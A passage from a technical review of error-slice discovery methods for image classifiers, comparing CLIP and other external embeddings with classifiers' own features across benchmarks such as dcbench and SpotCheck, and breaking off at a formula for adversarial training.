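A random pick from thousands of phrases would almost never be correct. Domino's top phrase was still wrong in about three cases out of five, so a user should read several phrases and check them against the images. In some of these cases Domino did not find the slice at all, and in others it found the slice but misnamed it. The planted slices had names by design, but a real slice may be harder to put into words, and a one-word template cannot express a combination such as "small and half hidden".

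### Failures as a direction

Instead of looking for clusters, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction in CLIP space along which a category's images become harder for the classifier. They take held-out images of one category and mark each as +1 if the classifier was right and −1 if it was wrong. They then train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary that separates the two sets by as wide a margin as possible. With xᵢ as the CLIP embedding and sᵢ as the mark, it minimises

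½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − sᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)).

A small first term means a wide margin. The second term penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary. The lower an image's value of w · x + b, the more strongly the SVM predicts an error.

The same formula can score captions. Jain and colleagues start with a general caption for the category, such as "a photo of a cat", with embedding *r*. For a more specific caption with embedding *c*, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", they compute c − r, scale it to length 1 and score it with the SVM. The caption with the lowest score describes the failure. This is more direct than Domino's step because it doesn't require averaging over a group.

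In the main test, a classifier had to tell old faces from young ones. The training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Of the test images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors, 89% showed old women or young men, although these groups made up 33% of the data.

Comparing with 33% overstates the improvement. The classifier was right on about 55% of the two disadvantaged groups and 91% of the others, so a plain list of its mistakes would already have been about 70% old women and young men. The SVMs raised the share to 89% because a flat boundary can capture only a simple pattern, so they tended to leave out errors with other causes.

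Jain and colleagues also report that their method picked out these groups more consistently than Domino did. For old faces, their captions included "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", which has the wrong age but identifies gender as the problem. Domino's included "a photo of tina turner". Part of this difference probably comes from the phrases each method could choose from. Jain and colleagues built theirs from the dataset's list of facial attributes plus words for age and gender, while Domino's came from a language model.

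The test on rare slices used CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 broader groups of five. In each group, one category, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals, lost 75% of its training images. The SVM's top caption named that category in 80% of the groups, and one of its top two captions did so in 95%. These figures are not comparable with Domino's because each SVM ranked only five captions, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

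The method also produced plausible findings on data without planted slices. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier trained on a fifth of the usual data, it marked white cats on grass as hard and brown cats indoors as easy. Jain and colleagues checked these findings by using CLIP to select the test images closest to each caption. Averaged over the categories, the classifier was less accurate on the images selected for "hard" captions than on those selected for "easy" ones. On ImageNet, errors on tench, a kind of fish, were related to whether a person was holding the fish.

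An SVM can also be scored on how well it predicts errors on images it was not trained on. In the face experiment, this score rose with the strength of the planted correlation. A low score may mean that the errors have no simple pattern, or none that CLIP represents. Domino, by contrast, returns groups even when there is no pattern.

The main drawback is that the SVM finds only one direction per category. If a classifier fails on huskies in snow and also on huskies at night, that direction may capture only the more prominent failure or a mixture of both. Domino can put the two failures in separate clusters.

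### The gap between images and text

Both methods compare image embeddings with text embeddings, but CLIP places the two in separate regions of its embedding space, a separation known as the modality gap. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found that the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, which is large when every vector has length 1.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues observed that an untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and that two encoders with different random weights have different cones. They argue that the gap exists before training and that training preserves it. Schrodi and colleagues found that a gap can appear even when training starts without one, and that training can close a large gap if the captions describe everything that varies in the images. They therefore attribute the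 gap mainly to information missing from the captions.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the contrastive loss itself. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on randomly altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so neither encoder handled text. At low temperatures the two sets of embeddings still separated. The loss compares each item only with items from the other encoder, so training can push mismatched pairs apart by moving the two sets away from each other. Adding comparisons within each set to the loss shrank the gap.

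The gap does not affect clustering, which uses only image embeddings, but it could distort the descriptions. Both methods largely prevent this by subtracting embeddings of the same type. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) found in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* that the gap is close to a constant vector *g*, so an image's embedding is roughly its caption's embedding plus *g*. Domino subtracts one average image embedding from another, and Jain and colleagues subtract one caption embedding from another, so *g* cancels in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that *g* is perpendicular to the directions in which images differ, so it adds almost nothing when Domino multiplies a phrase's embedding by a difference between image embeddings.

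The cancellation works better for averages than for single images. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gap's direction and the average gap, which would be 1 if the gap were constant, and found 0.94 for category averages and 0.70 for individual pairs. Results from Schrodi and colleagues suggest an even looser match. They ranked each category's nearest neighbours by images and by text, and in most of their tests the two rankings agreed no better than unrelated ones would. This may be one reason Domino's top phrase is often wrong. Shifting the two regions together is not a reliable fix, since earlier attempts reviewed in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) sometimes made the model perform worse.

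### What an outside view makes possible, and what it misses

Domino needs only labelled images and the classifier's predictions, and Jain and colleagues' method needs only a record of which predictions were right. Developers can therefore use either method on a classifier they can access only through a company's online service. They can also compute the CLIP embeddings once and reuse them for every classifier they test on the same images.

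Konforti and colleagues object that using a separate model such as CLIP to explain a classifier's errors can lead to the wrong cause. If most of the snow photographs are also low in contrast, a developer using CLIP may blame snow when the classifier is reacting to the contrast. A caption is best treated as a hypothesis, which the developer can test with snowy photographs of normal contrast. Konforti and colleagues instead search the internal concepts that a classifier uses to make its decision, but this requires a classifier designed to use such concepts.

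CLIP's training data also limit what it can represent. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected it to do poorly on specialised images such as X-rays, so they trained separate encoders on medical images and their reports. They also warn that embeddings learned from web data may reflect social biases, and that a search based on them could miss failures on groups of people or concepts that are scarce online, though they did not measure how often this happens. Even for ordinary photographs, CLIP embeddings may omit visual details that another external encoder captures.

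Alblas and colleagues encountered some of these difficulties when grouping 289 images of military vehicles, a subject they expected to be scarce in CLIP's training data. The images came from three videos, and the groups largely matched the videos. One group was almost entirely low-quality footage, and accuracy there was 44%, compared with 79% or more in every other group. The embeddings had isolated a serious failure slice, but its generated description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", didn't mention the poor image quality. The unfamiliar subject may not be the only reason for these problems, since three videos offer little variety and a separate generative model wrote the descriptions.

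## Do external encoders recover more planted slices in photographs?

Measuring what an embedding contributes requires changing the embedding while keeping the search algorithm fixed. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this with Domino's clustering on about a thousand sets of photographs, and Jain and colleagues with their SVMs on the old and young faces. With trained classifiers, external encoders beat the classifier's own features in both experiments, and an encoder trained without captions did as well as CLIP, or nearly as well.

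### How Domino's benchmark works

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, many of which are now public as dcbench. Each setting has a labelled dataset, a classifier trained on it, and a record of which images belong to the planted slice. A program generated the settings from datasets that already had detailed annotations, so every planted slice has a name.

The photographs came from CelebA, which has over 200,000 pictures of celebrities annotated with 40 attributes, and from ImageNet, whose categories form a hierarchy. An ImageNet classifier might detect vehicles, for example, a broad category that contains many narrower ones. To plant a rare slice, the program cut one narrow category down to between 1% and 10% of the broad one. To plant a noisy-label slice, it mislabeled 1% to 30% of the images in one narrow category.

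To plant a correlation slice, the program selected images so that the attribute to be predicted and a second attribute had a chosen correlation α, between 0.2 and 0.8. The number of images with both attributes has to be

n_both = α(n − 1)s_y s_c + n_y n_c / n,

where n is the total number of images, n_y and n_c are the numbers with each attribute, and s_y and s_c are the attributes' standard deviations. Suppose a set of 10,000 faces has 5,000 with neckties and 5,000 with eyeglasses. Each standard deviation is then 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8 requires 4,500 faces with both, 4,500 with neither, and 500 with each attribute alone. Those last two groups, 1,000 faces in all, break the correlation and form the slice.

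The settings with trained classifiers break down as follows.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Brain-wave recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Trained classifiers may also fail on groups nobody planted, and a method that finds one of these real failures gets no credit for it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore made a parallel collection with simulated classifiers, including 1,111 settings with photographs. In these settings, a program generates the predictions without running a network on the images. It draws each prediction at random from one of four distributions, depending on the image's true label and whether the image is in the planted slice. For photographs, the simulated classifier is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it. Its errors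 outside the slice follow no pattern, so there is almost certainly no other slice to find.

A simulated classifier has no internal features, so it can only be used to compare other embeddings. Its errors also depend only on whether an image belongs to a named group, which favors any embedding that separates things people can name. A real classifier may fail on only some of the images in a group, for reasons that have little to do with the group's name.

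### What changing the embedding did

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on four embeddings of the photographs, taken from CLIP, BiT (an encoder trained on a large labelled collection without captions), the classifier itself, and an untrained network with random weights.

With simulated classifiers, CLIP reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.570 (95% confidence interval 0.554 to 0.586). BiT scored 9 points lower (about 0.48), and the random network scored 23 points lower (about 0.34).

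Domino uses the true labels and the predictions as well as the embedding, so even a random network, which has learned nothing, can score high. In the necktie example, the slice makes up 10% of the faces. A simulated classifier gets 60% of the slice and 25% of the other faces wrong, so the slice accounts for 21% of the errors. At a correlation of 0.2, the slice would be 40% of the faces and 62% of the errors. Picking errors at random would therefore score between 0.21 and 0.62 on correlation slices like these. The embedding contributes whatever a method scores above that level.

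With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT tied, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. Because the same settings revealed a gap that large, the tie is unlikely to be due only to an insensitive test.

The reason CLIP's lead over BiT disappeared is less clear. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that scores are often lower with trained classifiers, because of the unplanted failures and because accuracy tends to drop less inside the planted slice. Either effect could shrink a 9-point lead. The mix of slices is probably not the reason, since correlation slices make up about half of the photograph settings in both collections.

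The 15-point deficit is consistent with how training shapes a classifier's features. Distinguishing tractors from trucks does little to help a network trained only to detect vehicles, whereas BiT and CLIP were trained on far more varied data, for which that distinction was useful.

Two details of the experiment probably widened the gap, however. First, the classifiers were small networks (ResNet-18) trained from random weights for at most ten passes through the data. Developers often start from a network already trained on a large collection, and its features may retain more of the distinctions that the new task doesn't need. Second, the rare and noisy-label slices in ImageNet are labelled categories. An encoder trained on a large labelled collection has probably learned many of those distinctions from its labels, which would not help it with a slice defined by lighting or an awkward camera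 angle.

The result also applies only to the penultimate features. The gradients that Wang and colleagues used in InfEmbed may be more informative, since InfEmbed beat Domino on these photographs, but it also used a different clustering method.

### Why correlation slices are the exception

The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own features was much smaller on correlation slices, which make up 53% of the settings. If the 15-point average counts every setting equally, the gap on the other slices must have been larger than 15 points. For example, a 5-point gap on correlation slices would imply a gap of about 26 points on the rest.

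Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute the exception to what the classifier had to learn. If eyeglasses help to predict neckties, training rewards the network for detecting eyeglasses, so its features encode them. The features of a man with glasses and no tie then differ from those of other people without ties in the direction that causes the error. A rare slice has too little effect on training to reward the network for detecting it. External encoders also have less room to improve results on correlation slices, where sorting images by true and predicted label already works well.

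The gap between external encoders and the classifier's own features may be smaller on correlation slices because external encoders handle faces less well than objects. According to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, every correlation slice in the public settings comes from CelebA, and every other slice in photographs comes from ImageNet. The X-ray settings make this explanation less likely, since one collection supplied the slices for all three causes there and the classifier's own features were again competitive only on correlation slices.

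More direct evidence comes from *FACTS* (2023), which describes a method for finding correlation slices. One of its tests uses photographs from six categories, each paired with its own background about 95% of the time. For example, most pictures taken on grass show birds. Each category therefore has five planted slices, one for each background that usually goes with another category. The method trains an extra classifier with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that it relies on backgrounds even more than an ordinary classifier would. It then clusters the images in each category using CLIP embeddings and the extra classifier's six category scores. An ablation removed or replaced some of these inputs.

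| Information used for clustering | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted category only | 0.26 |
| CLIP only | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted category | 0.38 |
| Category scores only | 0.58 |
| CLIP and category scores | 0.62 |

Six category scores from a biased classifier outperformed CLIP by 20 points, and adding CLIP to them gained only 4. This is partly because each background in the test goes with one category, so a plant on grass gets a higher score for "bird", and the six scores together nearly identify the background. The predicted category alone loses most of this information, because a plant on grass that is still classified correctly gets the same label as any other plant.

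These scores came from a classifier made to depend on the correlation, so they overstate what an ordinary classifier would provide. On the training images, the biased classifier was 23 points less accurate when the background broke the correlation than when it followed it. For an ordinary classifier at its best training accuracy, the difference was only 0.1 points, presumably because it had memorised the images that broke the correlation.

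### The same test with a direction instead of clusters

Memorisation also matters in the ablation by Jain and colleagues. Their classifier labelled faces as old or young, and its training set had relatively few old women and young men. They fitted the SVMs to embeddings of held-out images, 1,795 from each of the four groups. The embeddings came from CLIP, from Inception (a network trained to recognise ImageNet's categories), or from the classifier's penultimate layer.

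To compare the three, Jain and colleagues ranked the test images of each age from most to least likely to be misclassified and counted how many of the top images showed the disadvantaged gender. Inception did only slightly worse than CLIP. The ranking from the classifier's own features closely matched a ranking by the classifier's confidence, which picked out old women and young men less consistently.

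The algebra of the final layer makes this last result almost inevitable. The classifier labels an old face correctly when its score for "old" is higher than its score for "young", that is, when

(w_old − w_young) · g(x) + (b_old − b_young) > 0.

This condition describes a flat boundary in the space of the classifier's own features, with every correctly classified old face on one side and every misclassified one on the other. The SVM is trained to find a flat boundary between right and wrong predictions, so at best it recovers the classifier's own decision rule. The left-hand side of the condition is also the classifier's log-odds that the face is old, so ranking faces by their distance from the boundary amounts to ranking them by confidence. The match is close but not exact, because Jain and colleagues rescaled all embeddings to length 1 before fitting the SVM.

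CLIP and Inception contain no such ready-made boundary, so the SVM finds a simple pattern that many of the errors share, which in this dataset is gender. The classifier's own features almost certainly contain information about gender too, because the classifier uses gender to guess age. Their poor result shows that an SVM trained to predict errors is the wrong tool for extracting that information. A method that looks for clusters could still succeed.

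Jain and colleagues found another problem when they applied the SVMs to the training images. The classifier had fitted those images almost perfectly, and the SVM based on the classifier's own features predicted that it would get them all right, including the old women and young men. Jain and colleagues suggest that the classifier had memorised the few old women in its training set, giving them features unlike those of old women it had never seen.

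This rules out one practical use of the method, finding hard training images and giving them more weight when retraining. With CLIP embeddings, the SVMs could still flag such images. Doubling the weight of the flagged images raised accuracy on young men from 56.8% to 59.0% and on old women from 54.2% to 56.8%. Doubling the weight of all the young men and old women, using the dataset's gender annotations, gave 60.0% and 56.9% respectively. The improvements from the SVMs are small, but they are most of what was possible with this kind of reweighting.

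### Is it the captions or the other data?

CLIP differs from a typical classifier in that it learned from captions and from other images. BiT and Inception partly separate these two factors because they also learned from other images, but with only category labels. BiT tied with CLIP on trained classifiers, and Inception came close to CLIP on faces. Inception's result is especially informative because ImageNet's labels don't include gender, so the network wasn't trained to predict the property that defined the slice.

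Most of the advantage over the classifier's own features therefore seems to come from training on other, more varied data. A developer may not need an encoder that can process text just to find slices, but does need one to describe them automatically, because neither BiT nor Inception can compare an image with a phrase. Jain and colleagues similarly recommend any embedding that captures important features and is independent of the classifier's training data, with captioning as an additional benefit of CLIP.

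CLIP's 9-point lead with simulated classifiers could come partly from its training on captions, but CLIP and BiT also differ in their training images and network design. A clean test would train two encoders of the same design on the same images, one with captions and one without.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* comes nearer to this with its own search algorithm, MCSD, which connects each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. MCSD then selects a fixed share of the images so that their losses are high and many of them are neighbours of one another. The classifier had to detect blond hair in the full CelebA dataset, which had no planted slices. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the group that MCSD found with each embedding.

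| Embedding | Accuracy on group: blond | Accuracy on group: not blond |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 33.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 29.3% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet labels (ResNet-50) | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| All images in the category | 76.4% | 98.2% |

Searches with all three embeddings found groups on which the classifier failed badly. The two ResNet-50 encoders have similar designs, and each found the worse group in one of the two categories, so captions gave no consistent advantage. In the sample images from the first encoder's blond group, every face was male, which matches the known tendency of such classifiers to associate blond hair with women. The experiment supports the view that captions are unnecessary for finding slices, but it had no planted slices to score against. It also left out the classifier's own features, so it can't show how external encoders compare with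 them.

The same study also raises doubts about the benchmark. In the 886 public settings, many of which have more than one planted slice, it found that the classifier did better on a number of those slices than it did overall. A search for failures shouldn't be expected to return these slices, so the study scored only the worst planted slice in each setting. If Eyuboglu and colleagues' averages include slices on which the classifier does well, the scores partly measure how well an embedding separates named content, whether or not the classifier fails on it, which may favour external encoders.

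How much an embedding helps may also depend on the search algorithm. When the study gave CLIP embeddings to four methods, their precision-at-10 on rare slices ranged from 18% for PlaneSpot to 61% for MCSD, with Domino at 53%. That 43-point range is much wider than the 15 points between embeddings in Domino's ablation. PlaneSpot came last on all three causes, although it had the best discovery rate in Plumb and colleagues' tests, where it searched the features it was designed for. The benchmarks also differ, but a ranking of embeddings obtained with Domino's clustering may not hold for a method designed to search the classifier's own features.

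## When do the classifier's own features do better?

Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to search a classifier's own features, but they also ran it on BiT embeddings. BiT greatly improved the results on CelebA and worsened them on the three other datasets.

### GEORGE with BiT embeddings

After clustering, GEORGE trains a second classifier to minimise the highest average loss of any cluster. The closer the clusters are to the true groups, the more this should help the group the first classifier did worst on. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the worst group was blond men, who make up 6% of the blond faces.

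| Groups used for the second training | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.3% |
| Clusters of the classifier's own features | 53.7% |
| Clusters of BiT embeddings | 87.3% |
| True groups | 89.3% |

The clusters differed just as much. With the classifier's own features, the cluster that best matched blond men contained about 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. With BiT's features, the best-matching cluster contained about 68% of the blond men, who made up 93% of the cluster.

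However, the comparison also changed how the features were reduced and clustered. GEORGE uses the silhouette score to choose how to reduce the classifier's features, and on CelebA this left a single number, which measures how far an image lies from the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering on this number amounts to picking out the images the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. Clustering on it is similar to using the confidence-only embedding in the example of dogs in snow, which mixed errors of every sort. For BiT, they kept all 2,048 numbers and used a different clustering algorithm. When Plumb and colleagues later reduced a CelebA classifier's own features to a two-dimensional map, blond men stood out clearly, so GEORGE probably discarded information that the features contained.

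On Waterbirds, GEORGE also reduced the classifier's features to that one number, but here they did better than BiT's. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 63.3% with ordinary training to 76.2% with clusters of the classifier's own features. Sohoni and colleagues report that BiT did significantly worse on the datasets other than CelebA. On photographs of skin lesions, even training with the true groups brought no improvement, so the second classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of cluster quality there. However, BiT's clusters matched the known groups in that dataset less well.

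BiT failed most clearly on handwritten digits. The task was to separate digits below five from the rest, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s to create a rare slice. In 80% of the trials, the classifier's own features produced a cluster that contained about 74% of the 8s. About 54% of the images in that cluster were 8s, compared with only 1.2% of the images in their category. With BiT, the 8s never formed their own cluster. Accuracy on the worst digit was 93.9% with ordinary training, 95.7% with GEORGE's usual clusters and 96.8% with the true groups.

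A developer would have had trouble predicting which embedding to use. BiT's clusters had a much lower silhouette score on every dataset, including CelebA, where choosing by that score would have been a mistake. The score is high for compact, well-separated clusters, whether or not they correspond to failures. Sohoni and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters with a small set of images whose groups are known, but this only works if someone has already thought of the relevant groups.

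### How SpotCheck works

In all of these datasets, the classifier may have failures that nobody has labelled, so a group that a method returns but that matches no known slice could be a mistake or a real discovery. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this uncertainty.

A program draws simple images with a background and up to four kinds of object: squares, rectangles, circles and text. Six to eight properties vary between images, each with two possible values. An object may be present or absent, blue or orange, solid or striped, and the background may be plain or speckled. A ResNet-18 network has to decide whether the image contains a square.

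Each planted slice is a combination of five to seven values, such as a blue striped square with text on a speckled background. The program gives every training image in the slice the wrong label but labels the test images correctly. The networks reached 99% accuracy outside the planted slices and almost zero inside them, leaving few errors that could form another slice.

The discovery rate and the false discovery rate depend on two thresholds, both 0.8 in SpotCheck. A returned group matches a slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice, and a method recovers the slice if its matching groups together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. Suppose the only planted slice consists of 100 photographs of dogs in snow, and a method returns three groups. The first has 50 images, 45 of them from the slice. The second has 60 images, 15 from the slice, and the third has 45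 images, 40 from the slice. The first and third groups match the slice, with precisions of 0.90 and 0.89, and together they contain 85 of its 100 images, so the method has recovered the slice and its discovery rate is 1. The second group matches nothing, so the false discovery rate is 1/3.

Pooling the matching groups is reasonable because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can conclude that the classifier fails on zebras.

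Plumb and colleagues calculate the false discovery rate using only the networks for which a method recovers at least one slice. A low false discovery rate is therefore only impressive alongside a high discovery rate.

### Giving Domino the classifier's own features

The main test used 100 networks with one to three slices each, and every method could return up to ten groups.

| Method | Embedding | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
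|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own features | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | Classifier's own features | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Domino, modified | Classifier's own features | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The first three rows don't isolate the effect of the embedding. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that PlaneSpot and Domino also differ in how they use the classifier's predictions. PlaneSpot also clusters in far fewer dimensions than Domino.

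The last row is the controlled test, in which Plumb and colleagues kept Domino's clustering and replaced only the embedding. The discovery rate rose by 0.16, about three times the uncertainty in the difference, and the false discovery rate fell to PlaneSpot's level. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on photographs and got the opposite result.

The embedding accounts for two-thirds of the 0.24 gap in discovery rate between Domino and PlaneSpot, and the remaining 0.08 must come from the search. Modified Domino and Spotlight both used the classifier's own features, so the search also explains why modified Domino had fewer false discoveries.

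Some choices in how the search was set up mattered more than the embedding. On 50 further networks, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.85 when it reduced the features to two dimensions and 0.53 when it reduced them to 16. On the 20 networks used for tuning, removing the classifier's confidence from PlaneSpot's clustering lowered the discovery rate from 0.95 to 0.57. Poor choices like these could therefore hide the advantage of a good embedding.

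PlaneSpot's failures also came largely from its search. On average, 57% of the images in the slices it missed were in groups that merged two or more slices. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps of the ten networks where merging was most common. In eight of them, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering algorithm had merged slices that the features had separated.

### The order changes on photographs

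Plumb and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for the objects in each picture. The networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some planted slices were images of a single kind of object, such as zebras, and others were images of combinations, such as elephants with people.

Mislabelling caused failures less reliably here, because a network trained on mislabelled images of elephants with people might still recognise such elephants in the test images. The researchers therefore kept only the 65 of 90 networks whose recall, the share of target objects they detected, was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside it. They also lowered both thresholds to 0.5. They could not calculate a false discovery rate because the networks might have had failures that nobody planted.

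PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.48, Domino 0.38 and Spotlight 0.14. Domino had overtaken Spotlight, but PlaneSpot's lead over Domino was small enough to be due to chance. The ranking is weak evidence about the effect of the embedding, since the best and worst methods both searched the classifier's own features. Spotlight may have done badly because its minimum region size was tuned on SpotCheck and might not suit slices of photographs.

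The average also hides differences between networks. Domino beat PlaneSpot when a network's only slice was a single kind of object. PlaneSpot did better when there were several such slices, and the two performed similarly when the only slice was a combination of objects.

A smaller experiment used 16,000 animal pictures from another collection, OpenImages. The networks had to distinguish birds from other animals, and each slice was a type of bird, such as chickens. With the coverage threshold lowered further, to 0.3, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.61, Domino 0.57 and Spotlight 0.56. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

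The two experiments with photographs did not include the modified version of Domino. They show that methods based on the classifier's own features can compete with Domino, but not which embedding would be better with the same search.

### Are the images too unfamiliar for an external encoder?

Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP did poorly on SpotCheck because the benchmark's artificial images are unlike the web images CLIP was trained on. COCO's photographs are probably much more similar to those web images. This would help reconcile the SpotCheck result with that of Eyuboglu and colleagues, whose photographs of faces and everyday objects should also suit CLIP.

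The experiment with GEORGE offers some support. BiT, a network trained on a large collection of images, did well on faces but failed to separate the handwritten 8s. A network trained on digits has to learn the shapes of pen strokes, which are of little use for recognising objects in photographs.

The change of order on COCO is only limited evidence that CLIP does better when the images are familiar. If familiarity explained the change, Domino, which uses CLIP, should have gained on PlaneSpot as well as on Spotlight. The gap between Domino and PlaneSpot did shrink, from 0.24 to 0.10, but the thresholds and the kinds of slice also changed. Spotlight fell much further than PlaneSpot, though both searched the same features, so its larger fall must have had another cause.

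The classifier's own features also did better than BiT on Waterbirds, whose images of birds against natural backgrounds should be familiar to BiT, so unfamiliar images can't explain every case. Wang and colleagues also beat Domino on ordinary photographs with a method based on the classifier's gradients, although they changed the clustering as well as the embedding.

### Does planting slices by mislabelling favour the classifier's own features?

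The way Plumb and colleagues planted the slices may also have affected the result, which they acknowledge is an open question. The explanation below is inferred from how the networks learn, and their experiments did not test it directly.

A SpotCheck network can get nearly all of a planted slice wrong only if its features separate the slice from other images with squares. Training on the wrong labels therefore pushes the features toward the distinction that the search needs. A slice that is rare but correctly labeled does not have this effect.

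The errors are also unusually concentrated in the planted slices. Suppose 1,000 test images contain squares and 60 of them belong to a single slice. A network that misclassifies all 60 and 1% of the other images makes about 69 errors, 87% of them in the slice. A list of all the errors would therefore be precise enough to pass SpotCheck's test. The task is harder when the slices are smaller or when there are several to tell apart.

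Domino receives the network's predictions whichever embedding it uses, so it always has some information about the errors. With CLIP, the clustering also depends on 128 embedding dimensions, which may arrange the images by other properties and outweigh the predictions. With the network's own features, the embedding and the predictions both separate the slice from the other squares, which makes clustering easier.

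In SpotCheck, PlaneSpot and Spotlight were also less sensitive to which properties defined a slice than Domino and Barlow, the two methods that used external encoders. For example, it mattered less to them whether the definition included stripes or a circle. This fits the same account, because mislabelling forces the network to learn whatever combination defines the slice, whereas an external encoder will represent some properties better than others. All the methods had more difficulty when the definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. The networks failed on almost every image in those slices, so they must have learned this distinction too. A property can therefore affect the classifier's answer and still be hard to recover by clustering.

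How much the network can reduce its loss by separating the slice depends on how many of the slice's labels are wrong. If 30% are wrong, the network minimises its loss on the slice by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7, so it still classifies these images correctly. The loss-minimising probability falls to zero if all the labels are wrong. Plumb and colleagues tried several ways of planting slices in 50 further cases.

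| Treatment of the slice in training | Cases in which the network learned the planted failures |
|---|---|
| All labels wrong | 50 of 50 |
| Each label wrong with probability 0.5 | 36 of 50 |
| Each label wrong with probability 0.3 | 5 of 50 |
| All images in the slice removed | 0 of 50 |

SpotCheck includes no rare slices because its images are so simple that the networks recognised squares even in combinations they had never seen (last row). The table also shows how much SpotCheck differs from the photograph settings of Eyuboglu and colleagues, who mislabelled at most 30% of the images in a noisy-label slice. Their classifier therefore had much less to gain from separating the affected images. Their results favoured external encoders least on correlation slices, where learning the correlated property does help the classifier fit its training labels.

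Konforti and colleagues more recently tested slices caused by correlations and scarcity, but none caused by mislabelling. Their datasets included MetaShift, in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and MNIST-Sum, in which a network adds two handwritten digits. The scores are precision-at-10 for ordinary classifiers.

| Dataset | Domino, with CLIP | GEORGE, with the classifier's own features |
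|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Domino scored higher on all four datasets, although the differences on CelebA and MNIST-Sum were not statistically significant. GEORGE was not ahead even on the digits in MNIST-Sum, which counts against the idea that unfamiliar images alone give the classifier's own features an advantage. We would expect the results across the table if mislabelling had helped those features in SpotCheck. But the methods also search differently, and Spotlight, which used the same kind of features as GEORGE, scored no more than 0.25 on any of these datasets.

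The ranking also changed with the type of network. Konforti and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which predict properties that people can name and then use them to choose a category. With one version, trained in two stages, GEORGE scored 0.83 on MetaShift and Domino scored 0.70. On Waterbirds, switching to that version lowered GEORGE's score from 0.34 to 0.22 and raised Domino's to 0.72, so training a network on named properties doesn't reliably make its own features easier to search.

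Mislabelling can't be the only reason a classifier's own features do better. The handwritten 8s in GEORGE's experiment were a rare slice with correct labels, and the classifier's features isolated them better than BiT's did. Learning the shape of an 8 helps a network decide that the digit is at least five, so training may have rewarded telling 8s apart from other digits.

A direct test would be to run both versions of Domino on the COCO photographs. If unfamiliar images were CLIP's main problem, the version with CLIP should do better there. If mislabelling were the main reason for the SpotCheck result, the classifier's own features should keep their advantage, because the researchers planted the COCO slices in the same way.

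A classifier's own features can also help find failures that researchers did not plant. Hohman and colleagues (2019) found in *Summit* that an ImageNet classifier relied on the hands holding the fish to recognise tench, which suggests that it would fail when nobody was holding one. Plumb and colleagues examined a map of an ImageNet classifier's own features and suspected that the classifier struggled with tench underwater. They collected new photographs from the web, 40 of each kind, and the classifier was right on all 40 tench held by people, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. The lack of a person therefore does not seem to have been the main problem, though five errors in 40 are too few to settle the matter. Plumb and colleagues did not make a map from CLIP embeddings, which might have shown the same pattern.

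## Why use an adversarially robust encoder, and how does it explain failures?

Barlow, the method of Singla and colleagues, defines each slice it returns by a rule about one or a few features that a person can learn to recognise, such as "purses for which the buckle feature is low". Clustering methods, by contrast, return groups of images, and someone still has to work out what the images in each group have in common. Barlow's rules are only useful if the individual numbers in an embedding mean something to people, so Singla and colleagues took their features from a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

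### Training against the worst small change

An adversarial perturbation is a barely visible change to an image that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can compute one from the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation δ could cause:

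min_θ E [ max L_θ(x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ.

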